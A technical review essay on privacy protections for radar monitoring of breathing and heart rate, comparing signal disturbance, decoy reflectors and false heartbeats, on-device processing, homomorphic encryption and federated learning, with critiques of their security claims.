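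The other sign is that accuracy on protected data fell with longer recordings, from 37.75% for 10-second segments to 32.62% for 30-second ones. More data normally helps a recogniser, and an attacker with 30 seconds could cut them into three pieces, identify each one and take a vote. Unless the system disturbs longer segments more strongly, the true risk can't be lower for 30 seconds than for 10, so the recogniser must have made poor use of the extra data.

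### Did the test data come from separate sittings?

The recordings came from different days, so Li and colleagues could have run a strict test on sittings left out of training. They report an 80 to 20 split between training and test data but don't say whether they separated the data by sitting. Neighbouring segments overlap, so if the researchers divided the segments at random, many test segments shared several seconds of breathing with a training segment.

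Unlike the weak recogniser, shared data makes identification easier, so a test on a separate day might give less than 32.62% with protection and would probably give less than 83.38% without it. Tru-RM might therefore remove a larger or a smaller share of the identity than the table suggests. Only a new test could show which, with the defence fixed, a fresh recogniser and an unseen day.

### What the key protects

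Li and colleagues also argue that nobody without the key could undo the disturbance. They state a limit on the mutual information between the disturbed signal and the original:

I(disturbed; original) ≤ H(k) − ε

H(k) is the uncertainty of the key, which is 128 bits for a key of 128 random zeros and ones. ε is a safety margin, which they set at 32 bits. They conclude that an attacker would need at least 2⁹⁶ attempts to recover the signal, and that this meets a 128-bit security standard.

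This argument has several problems. Li and colleagues state the inequality as a condition the system should satisfy, but they never derive it from the formulas for the noise and the timing shift. They also chose the value of ε themselves. Finally, 2⁹⁶ attempts would correspond to 96-bit security.

The limit wouldn't protect identity even if it held. It allows the disturbed signal to reveal up to 96 bits about the original, and picking one person out of 13 takes only 3.7 bits. A longer key would loosen the limit, since a 256-bit key would allow a leak of 224 bits, whereas in a good cipher a longer key allows less to leak.

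Counting keys also wrongly assumes that every bit of the key matters. Most bits have almost no effect in the formula for the timing shift. The first bit can turn the angle by 180 degrees, the second by 90 and the third by 45. The eighth can turn it by only 1.4 degrees, and all the later bits together can add no more than that.

If the learned strength γ is 1, an attacker could therefore try the 256 combinations of the first eight bits and undo the shift to within about 1.4 degrees, leaving an error of about 2.5% in the personal part. Each doubling of γ adds one bit to guess, so even a strength of 1,000 would require trying only about 260,000 combinations, which is easy for a computer.

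The attacker would still have to know γ and the spacing of the bumps, and separate the shifted part from the rest of the signal. Someone with a copy of the device could probably find out both values.

Some keys also protect much less than others. One in eight random keys starts with three zeros, and when γ is 1, these keys never turn the angle by more than 45 degrees.

The shift also fades, because the later bumps are smaller. If the bumps start at the beginning of the segment and come one second apart, and a breath lasts four seconds, the angle moves by less than 1 degree after ten seconds. Closer spacing makes the shift fade sooner, and with wider spacing only a few bits act during a segment. Yet the timing shift cut accuracy to 47.97%, so either γ was large or the software Li and colleagues ran differs from the printed formula.

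An attacker can identify a person without recovering the original breathing signal, because a recogniser can learn what each person's disturbed breathing looks like without the key. A key that stays the same for months could also help to link the recordings.

### Ghosts in the room

Tru-RM works only if whoever runs the radar installs it, so it doesn't help someone who distrusts the manufacturer, or a tenant whose neighbour has a radar against the shared wall. In *RF-Protect*, Shenoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) say that jamming the radar would also disrupt Wi-Fi and is largely illegal. They instead built a reflector that makes the radar detect people in the home who aren't there.

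Their device exploits the way an FMCW radar reads distance from the beat frequency. The reflector switches its reflection on and off very quickly, which adds the switching rate to the beat frequency, so the radar places the echo farther away than it is:

extra distance = c × f / 2S

Here f is the switching rate, c is the speed of light and S is the rate at which the radar's frequency rises. The test radar rose from 6 to 7 GHz in 500 microseconds. To make a ghost appear 5 metres behind the reflector, the device has to switch about 67,000 times a second, which cheap electronics can do. Changing the switching rate makes the ghost appear to walk, so software that removes stationary objects doesn't remove it.

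The device controls the ghost's direction with six antennas spaced about 20 centimetres apart on a panel. It reflects from one antenna at a time, and the ghost appears to move sideways on the radar as the reflection passes from one antenna to the next. A neural network trained on about 7,000 ten-second recordings of people walking in an office generates the ghost's paths. For a ghost that sits still, another component imitates a breathing chest by shifting the phase of the reflection in a slow cycle.

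Shenoy and colleagues created 90 false paths, half in an office and half in a home. After correcting for any shift or rotation of the whole path, the positions the radar measured were a median of 12.7 centimetres from the intended ones in the home and 24.5 in the office. The radar could only separate objects at least 15 centimetres apart. In a survey, 32 people each judged five real and five false paths. They judged 58% of the real paths and 56% of the false ones to be real, so they couldn't tell the difference. Trained software might be able to, and the false paths still differed somewhat from real walking on a standard measure of similarity.

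RF-Protect hides how many people are at home and which movements are real. The ghosts must come and go at random, because an eavesdropper can subtract a ghost that is always there. Shenoy and colleagues calculated that, in a home with four occupants, ghosts hide the most when each is present about half the time.

The real people's breathing remains in the data, though. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that an eavesdropper guessing among N real and M false breathing patterns would pick a real one with probability N / (M + N). That holds if the patterns look equally real, but Shenoy and colleagues published only a short comparison of one false curve with one human curve, and did not test identification. An eavesdropper with a named recording of Ben could compare it with every pattern in the room and discard the ones that don't match, so false breathing protects Ben only if it resembles his.

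Using several radars could also expose the ghosts. A ghost's position depends on where the radar stands, so two radars would show the same ghost in different places, unlike a real person. Ghosts may also appear to walk through walls, and their echoes may vary less in strength than a person's.

The reflector was built for radars below 10 GHz, whose signals pass through walls. A mmWave radar like Li's raises its frequency 40 times as fast as the test radar, so the same switching would place the ghost only 12.5 centimetres behind the reflector instead of 5 metres.

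### False heartbeats

*Anti-Sensing* (2025) describes a wearable device that hides the wearer's heart rate by moving back and forth like a beating heart. It targets ultra-wideband radar, which spreads its signal over a very wide range of frequencies and can work through walls. The false movement misleads software that looks for a heartbeat in the radar signal. But it misleads every radar equally, including one that the wearer's doctor uses.

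*PrivyWave* solves this with a shared key. The wearer carries a foil-covered silicone cushion in a chest pocket, and a pump inflates it in quick pulses that combine three false heart rates, for example 53, 79 and 101 beats per minute. A radar therefore detects four heart rates. A trusted radar uses the key, which lists the false rates, to filter them out.

Thirteen people wore the device while sitting 30 centimetres from a 77 GHz radar. Standard software misread their heart rate by an average of 21.3 beats per minute without the key, compared with 5.8 with it. For a sonar, which uses sound instead of radio waves, the errors were 42.0 without the key and 9.7 with it. The same cushion works on both because it physically moves.

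Some cases were again weaker than the average. Without the key, the error for the least protected participant was only 4.0. In further tests with one person, the device failed in a kitchen, where the error was 0.8 without the key and 1.0 with it. The researchers don't know why. When the wearer was turned 30 degrees to one side, the radar without the key had a lower error (3.3) than the trusted radar (5.0).

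*PrivyWave* includes a proof that an eavesdropper who knows the design but lacks the key can do almost no better than guess at random which of the four rates is real. With 65,536 possible rates, the eavesdropper's advantage over a 25% chance of guessing correctly is below 1 in 10,000. The proof assumes that the false rates follow the same distribution as real ones, and that the eavesdropper learns nothing except the four rates.

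Neither assumption is safe. A heart speeds up and slows down with breathing and effort, whereas the cushion in the experiment repeated the same ten-second pattern three times, so an eavesdropper could look for the rate that drifts. Watching over several days would also help. The real rate is the one that changes if the false rates stay the same, or the one that stays near its usual value if the key changes every day.

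A device on the wall or desk can produce a false heartbeat without moving parts. Rice University's *Scientists camouflage heart rate from invasive radar-based surveillance* describes MetaHeart, which uses a programmable metasurface, a thin panel whose reflections software can change, to send an invented heartbeat to a 77 GHz radar. In the laboratory, it made the radar report the chosen heartbeat with more than 98% accuracy, and it could make an empty room appear occupied.

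*Antenna Selection for Enhancing Privacy in Radar-Based Vital Sign Monitoring Systems* (2025) describes a way to protect people from an outsider who listens in on a legitimate radar. The radar switches between its transmitting antennas in a way that masks the true breathing and heart frequencies. Only an authorised receiver can undo the switching. The researchers tested this only in numerical experiments. The radar's owner still receives the full signal, so the method doesn't protect people from a manufacturer.

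| Defence | Breathing | Heart rate | Location or presence | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Protect | Adds false breathing; the real signal remains | Not tested | Hidden among ghosts | Not tested |
| Anti-Sensing | Not hidden | Masked by a false heartbeat | Not hidden | Not tested |
| PrivyWave | Not hidden | Hidden from radars without the key, in most tests | Not hidden | Not tested |
| MetaHeart | Not tested | Replaced by a false one | Can fake presence | Not tested |

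Hiding a person's heart rate does not make them unrecognisable. PrivyWave's slowest decoy, at 53 beats per minute, is far above any resting breathing rate, so a filter like Tru-RM's would remove the decoys and leave the breathing signal. Software that identifies people from breathing alone, as Kobayashi's did, could then work as before. The decoys might defeat a recogniser that uses the heartbeat, since they would dominate the fast movement it measures. But if Ben used the same three false heart rates every day, a radar that had never learned his breathing could track him by those rates.

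## Encrypting the data or keeping it on the device

Tru-RM and the false heartbeats protect people by changing the signal. The alternative is to leave the signal intact and limit who sees it. A radar can calculate the breathing rate itself and send only that, or it can encrypt its data so that a cloud service can calculate the rate without reading the data.

### A radar that sends only the rate

*Embedded Cardiorespiratory Monitoring Using a 77 GHz FMCW Radar* (Ślesicka, 2026) describes a system that does the whole calculation on the radar's own chip. The chip finds the range bin that holds the chest, unwraps the phase and filters it. A small neural network then estimates the breathing rate from the last 30 seconds and the heart rate from the last 10. Once a second, the chip sends a 32-byte packet with the time, the two rates, a quality score for each and the device's status. The radar's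 raw data would come to 3.9 megabytes (MB) a second, or 113 gigabytes (GB) over an eight-hour night, compared with 0.9 MB of results.

Ślesicka tested the system on 30 people aged 18 to 72, always on people whose recordings had not been used to train the network. Its breathing rates differed from a chest belt's by an average of 1.05 breaths per minute, close to Tru-RM's 1.2. The error was 0.68 when people sat still a metre away and 1.84 when they moved as instructed. Running the network used almost no extra energy, because the radar draws about 2.4 watts with or without the calculations.

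The company no longer receives the shape of each breath, but the breathing rate and heart rate are still clues to identity. If Anna and Ben have different resting pulses, the two rates may be enough to tell which of them a night's data came from. Low quality scores also show when a sleeper is restless, since the median score was 0.86 when people sat still and 0.43 when they moved.

The protection also depends on the device's software. Ślesicka's chip does not send the raw data or the waveform in normal use, but it can send them in its data-collection and fault-diagnosis modes. If a commercial device had similar modes, its manufacturer could switch them on remotely. A customer who monitored the home network might notice a stream of raw data but could easily miss a respiratory waveform, which at 20 readings a second needs only about 80 bytes a second.

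### What a clinician loses without the waveform

Someone who breathes 12 times a minute takes five seconds per breath. At that rate, they might breathe in for 2.4 seconds and out for 2.6, or in for 1.25 and out for 3.75. The second pattern could be a sign of narrowed airways, which slow the outgoing air. Doctors describe the pattern with the inspiratory-to-expiratory (I:E) ratio, the time spent breathing in divided by the time spent breathing out. They also use it to adjust ventilators.

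Trần, Oesten and colleagues (2026), in *Radar-based inspiratory-to-expiratory time ratio estimation*, tested whether radar can measure the ratio of time spent breathing in to time spent breathing out. They used existing recordings of 30 healthy people lying still under a 24 GHz radar. For comparison, electrodes measured the chest's electrical resistance, which changes as the lungs fill. The researchers averaged each measure within each of 532 two-minute stretches.

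| Measure | Average (electrodes) | Range of most differences between radar and electrodes | Correlation within each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (breaths per minute) | 12.1 | −1.3 to 1.4 | 0.90 |
| Time breathing in (seconds) | 2.4 | −0.5 to 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Time breathing out (seconds) | 2.9 | −0.9 to 0.6 | 0.80 |
| I:E ratio | 0.87 | −0.23 to 0.35 | 0.55 |

On average, the radar's ratios were within the equivalence limits that Trần and colleagues had set. Ratios for individual stretches were less reliable, and 14% were off by more than 0.2. A small error in finding the top of the curve lengthens one phase and shortens the other, so it changes both parts of the ratio but hardly affects the breathing rate. Most of the disagreement came from a few people whose chest movements were small or irregular.

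A device that releases only the breathing rate withholds useful information, but if it releases the ratio without the waveform, nobody can check whether the number is wrong. Ratios above 1.5, for example, appeared only in the radar data. A doctor with the waveform could see whether the software had misplaced the peak.

Pauses in breathing are a stronger reason for keeping the waveform. Trần and colleagues discarded every breath longer than ten seconds, about 5% of the total, as unrealistic for healthy volunteers. In a patient with sleep apnoea, those breaths matter most. A device that discarded them could report a normal average and hide the illness. Trần and colleagues suggest that radar could help to detect apnoea, slowed breathing after anaesthesia, and discomfort in dying patients, but they tested none of these uses.

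A device could instead count the pauses and measure the ratio itself, then release those figures with the rate. But each extra figure would make the person easier to recognise, because Kobayashi's software told people apart by the timing of breathing in, breathing out and pausing. The patient's doctor already knows whose breathing it is, so the privacy risk comes mainly from companies that handle the data on the way. If the clinic does the analysis, ordinary encryption between the device and the clinic stops those companies from reading the data. Protecting the data is harder when a company has to do the analysis itself.

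### Calculating with encrypted numbers

A cloud service normally has to decrypt data before it can analyse them. Homomorphic encryption removes this step, because calculations on the encrypted numbers give the encrypted form of the right answer:

Enc(a) + Enc(b) = Enc(a + b)

Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a × b)

If a device encrypts 3 and 5 and the server multiplies the encrypted numbers, the result looks like random noise. The device decrypts it with its secret key and gets 15.

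With this method, the server can add, multiply and shift numbers along a list, but it cannot compare two encrypted numbers or choose its next step based on a result. Each encrypted number can also be multiplied only a limited number of times in a row. Ordinary radar software constantly compares numbers, for example to find the strongest range bin, so Ahmed and colleagues had to redesign each step for their system, mmFHE.

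The device removes still objects from the range profile, scales the numbers and encrypts them. It sends the encrypted profile to the cloud with the public keys needed for the calculation, but keeps the secret key. The cloud then does the calculation in four steps.

1. It finds the chest. It squares and adds the signal in each bin to get the bin's energy, E. Instead of picking the largest, it gives each bin a weight of E² and calculates a weighted average position:

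   position = Σ r × E_r² / Σ E_r²

   where r is the number of the bin. If bins 20, 21 and 22 have energies of 1, 10 and 2, their weights are 1, 100 and 4, and the position comes to 21.03. The device does the final division after decrypting the two sums.

2. It extracts the chest's signal. For each reading, it multiplies every bin's signal by a power of that bin's own strength and adds the results. The strongest bin dominates the total, so the sum is nearly the same as that bin's signal, and the cloud never learns which bin it was. It then filters the result into a breathing band and a heartbeat band.

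3. It measures the change of phase. The usual calculation uses an arctangent, which additions and multiplications cannot produce exactly. The echo has two components, I and Q, and for small changes

   Δφ ≈ Q_now × I_before − I_now × Q_before

   apart from a factor that depends on the strength of the echo. The right-hand side is proportional to the sine of the phase change, and the sine of a small angle is almost equal to the angle. A more accurate version adds further multiplications.

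4. It finds the rate. It multiplies the curve by fixed sine and cosine waves of each plausible frequency and adds up the products, which shows how strong each frequency is. It squares the strengths so that the largest stands out and takes a weighted average, as in the first step.

The longest chain contains 11 multiplications, which is within the limit. The cloud returns the encrypted breathing and heart rates, and optionally the encrypted waveform, and the device decrypts them.

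Encryption alone would not hide everything, because ordinary radar software takes longer when more people are in the room or someone moves. A company could learn about the scene by timing the software, without reading any data. mmFHE performs the same operations in the same order on every window of data, so its running time does not depend on the scene. Ahmed and colleagues prove this by showing that the operations in each step depend only on public settings, such as the number of range bins, and that this stays true when the steps run one after another.

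### The cost of encrypted breathing

The first version was far too slow because it encrypted every radar reading separately, although one encrypted block can hold 16,384 numbers. Packing all 200 readings from a ten-second window into one block made the system much faster.

| For each 10 seconds of data | Separate readings | Packed together |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted blocks | 800 | 4 |
| Upload | 4.3 GB | 22 MB |
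| Encryption on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer | 164 s | 0.84 s |
| Computing on one graphics card in the cloud | 99.5 s | 1.21 s |

At 1.21 seconds per window, one graphics card could keep up with about eight radars, though the calculation is still 434 times slower than on unencrypted data. An eight-hour night would require uploading 63 GB and downloading 95 GB of encrypted results. Many homes could not send that much, whereas Ślesicka's chip reports a night's rates in less than 1 MB.

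Encryption changed the calculated breathing rate by less than 0.001 breaths per minute. Ahmed and colleagues warn that this does not measure clinical accuracy, because they compared the encrypted calculation with the same calculation on unencrypted data. Both calculations could give the wrong rate for the patient. A ten-second window often holds only two or three breaths, and its basic frequency resolution is 6 breaths per minute, although the weighted average can give values in between. When Ślesicka shortened the breathing window from 30 seconds to 20, the average error rose from 0.94 to 1.31.

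A chip like Ślesicka's is therefore the better choice for measuring breathing rate alone. It sends a tiny fraction of the data, and the Raspberry Pi probably takes longer to encrypt a window than it would to calculate the rate. Encryption makes more sense for analysis too heavy for a small device. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Research Trends in mmWave Technologies for Medical Applications*, recognising activities in real time can require a graphics card or special hardware. But mmFHE is also too slow to do this in real time, since recognising gestures took it 5.76 seconds for every 3 seconds of data.

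The radar must also face a single person. If Anna and Ben lie in bed together and their echoes are similarly strong, the weighted sum mixes their breathing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest running the calculation separately for different directions and distances, but have not built this.

### Encrypting only the last step

RPRS, an earlier system that recognises movement paths from radar data, uses homomorphic encryption for less of the work. The device or a local server first processes the signal unencrypted, and the system encrypts only the final features before the cloud's neural network analyses them.

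Ahmed and colleagues object that the earlier stages remain visible to the local server and that their running time can reveal the scene. How much this matters depends on who controls that server. If Anna owns and trusts the server, RPRS exposes no more to the cloud than mmFHE, which also relies on a trusted device in the home. If the manufacturer or a landlord runs it, they see everything that encryption was meant to hide.

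Processing the signal unencrypted also allows higher accuracy. A reproduction of RPRS reached 95.0% on the public gesture data, compared with 84.5% for mmFHE. The encryption itself barely lowered mmFHE's accuracy, since the same calculation on unencrypted data reached 84.7%. mmFHE was less accurate because the limit on multiplications ruled out richer features and a larger network.

### What mmFHE leaves open

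The proofs assume that the cloud operator runs the agreed calculation, even if it tries to learn what it can from the data. A dishonest operator could run a different calculation on the encrypted data, such as a comparison with a stored description of Ben's breathing, and return the score in place of the breathing rate. The device would decrypt the score and treat it as a breathing rate. If the app then uploaded this "rate" to the user's account, the company would see how closely the breathing matched Ben's. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the device could recalculate randomly chosen windows itself, or that the cloud could prove which calculation it ran.

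Encryption also doesn't hide when the device sends data or from which network address. If the radar uploads only when someone is in bed, the manufacturer knows the household's bedtimes. Uploading all day would hide bedtimes but would use 190 GB a day.

Encryption protects data only until it is decrypted. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a decrypted breathing or heart waveform may still contain the information that let them match recordings of the same child. A clinic that needs the waveform therefore has to protect it in other ways once it arrives.

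mmFHE uses a type of encryption called CKKS. Researchers have found that someone who receives decrypted CKKS results, such as a breathing rate, can sometimes recover the secret key from the tiny rounding errors in them. Ahmed and colleagues consider mmFHE safe from this because the cloud never sees a decrypted result. But many sleep trackers save the night's results to an online account with the company that runs the cloud. A product that did this would need an extra safeguard, such as adding noise to the results.

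### Training without pooling recordings

Encryption and on-device processing protect data while software uses them. Manufacturers also need recordings to train that software in the first place. Federated learning lets them train it without collecting the recordings. The server sends a network to each device, which trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the weights, called an update. The server combines the updates:

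new weights = old weights + Σ (nᵢ / n) × Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the update from device i, nᵢ is the number of recordings on that device, and n is the total. The server then sends out the new network, and the process repeats.

*Enhancing Privacy-Preserving Personal Identification Through Federated Learning With Multimodal Vital Signs Data* (Hwang, Shi and Lee, 2023) applies federated learning to identifying people from signals such as radar and the heart's electrical activity. Federated learning keeps the training recordings separate, but it still produces software that recognises people, and whoever runs that software can use it on anyone whose signal they can get.

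More recent work focuses on health. *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning* (2026) describes a system that learns to recognize emotions from heart signals. Each person's heart has its own baseline, which makes it difficult to train one network for everyone, so the system first trains a version on each person's data.

*FedHUG* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses another problem, that people at home don't wear a second instrument to provide correct readings for training. The system measures the pulse from video or mmWave radar. It starts with a network trained on labelled data and adapts it to unlabelled data on each device. The server gives more weight to devices whose results stay consistent when the software slightly alters the input.

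To do this, the devices send, along with their updates, the average direction of their feature lists (each list treated as an arrow, as when matching radar recordings) and a measure of how tightly the lists cluster around it. Yang and colleagues do not regard this as private. But if a device recorded only Ben, the average direction would be a compact description of his signal, much like the template that a recognition system stores.

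### What the updates reveal

An update depends on the recordings that produced it, so it can carry information about them. One risk is that the server can tell who sent it. Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, divided motion-sensor recordings of 30 people among ten simulated devices, each with a different mix of activities. Software trained on the updates from the first eight rounds identified the sending device almost 100% of the time in the next twelve, compared with 10% for guessing.

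The ten devices did not correspond to ten people, so the software may have recognised each device's mix of activities rather than anyone's way of moving. In real homes, by contrast, each device would hold one household's breathing data. A network that identifies people might leak even more, because each home's update would mainly change the network's output for the people who live there.

As a defence, Akarma and colleagues limited the length of each update vector and added random noise. Limiting the length alone cut the attack's accuracy to 12.7%, while the trained network still recognised activities with 94.4% accuracy. This is puzzling, because the attack rescaled all updates to the same length before comparing them, so the limit should have removed little of the information it relied on. An attack designed to counter this defence might do better.

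The formal guarantee was also weak. Differential privacy, the usual standard, limits the factor by which one participant's data can change the probability of any result to about e^ε. Akarma and colleagues calculate an ε of about 296 for one of their recommended noise levels, and e²⁹⁶ is so large that the limit has no practical effect.

An attacker who already has recordings can use updates to find out whose they are. In *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (2024), the server's operator has a mixed set of records and wants to find those of one participant. The operator saves each version of the network that the participant's device uploads, then runs other records through it, some known to be the participant's and some known to be other people's. A second program learns how the network's predictions differ between these two groups and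 uses the differences to sort the mixed set. A manufacturer could try the same with unnamed breathing recordings and the updates from Ben's radar.

The most serious risk is that the server could rebuild the recordings themselves. In the usual attack, the server makes up a recording, calculates the update that recording would produce, and adjusts the recording until the calculated update matches the real one. Researchers disagree about how often this would work.

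Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94 to 100% of the pictures in batches of up to 128 without interfering in the training. They solved for the pictures directly instead of guessing and adjusting. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied the guessing method and think it is unlikely to recover pictures from modern, well-optimised networks, even from an update based on a single picture. They left out direct methods because these usually require the server to tamper with the network. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's result weakens that reason, but it comes from updates based on one batch and one training step, whereas devices often train for many steps before they send anything.

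Neither project tested breathing, which may be easier to rebuild than pictures. Ślesicka's network takes in 150 numbers for a breathing window and 200 for a heart window, and has 4,800 weights, so an update from one pair of windows would contain far more numbers than the windows do. Meijer (2025), in *TS-Inverse*, rebuilt series of measurements over time, such as electricity use, with errors at least two to ten times smaller than those of earlier methods. The attack gains accuracy by assuming that the series follows a trend and repeats regularly, and breathing also repeats. Training on many windows at once would make the attack harder.

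Such doubts have already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights might expose sensitive information, and the providers did not extend the project. The authority has since become more favourable to the technique, provided that projects assess its risks. In *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, also advises against assuming that updates or the finished network are anonymous.

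Secure aggregation would address much of the problem. The devices mask their updates so that the masks cancel out when the server adds the updates together, and the server can recover only the total. Akarma and colleagues consider the coordination too demanding for many small devices. The total also hides a household only if enough others take part in the same round.
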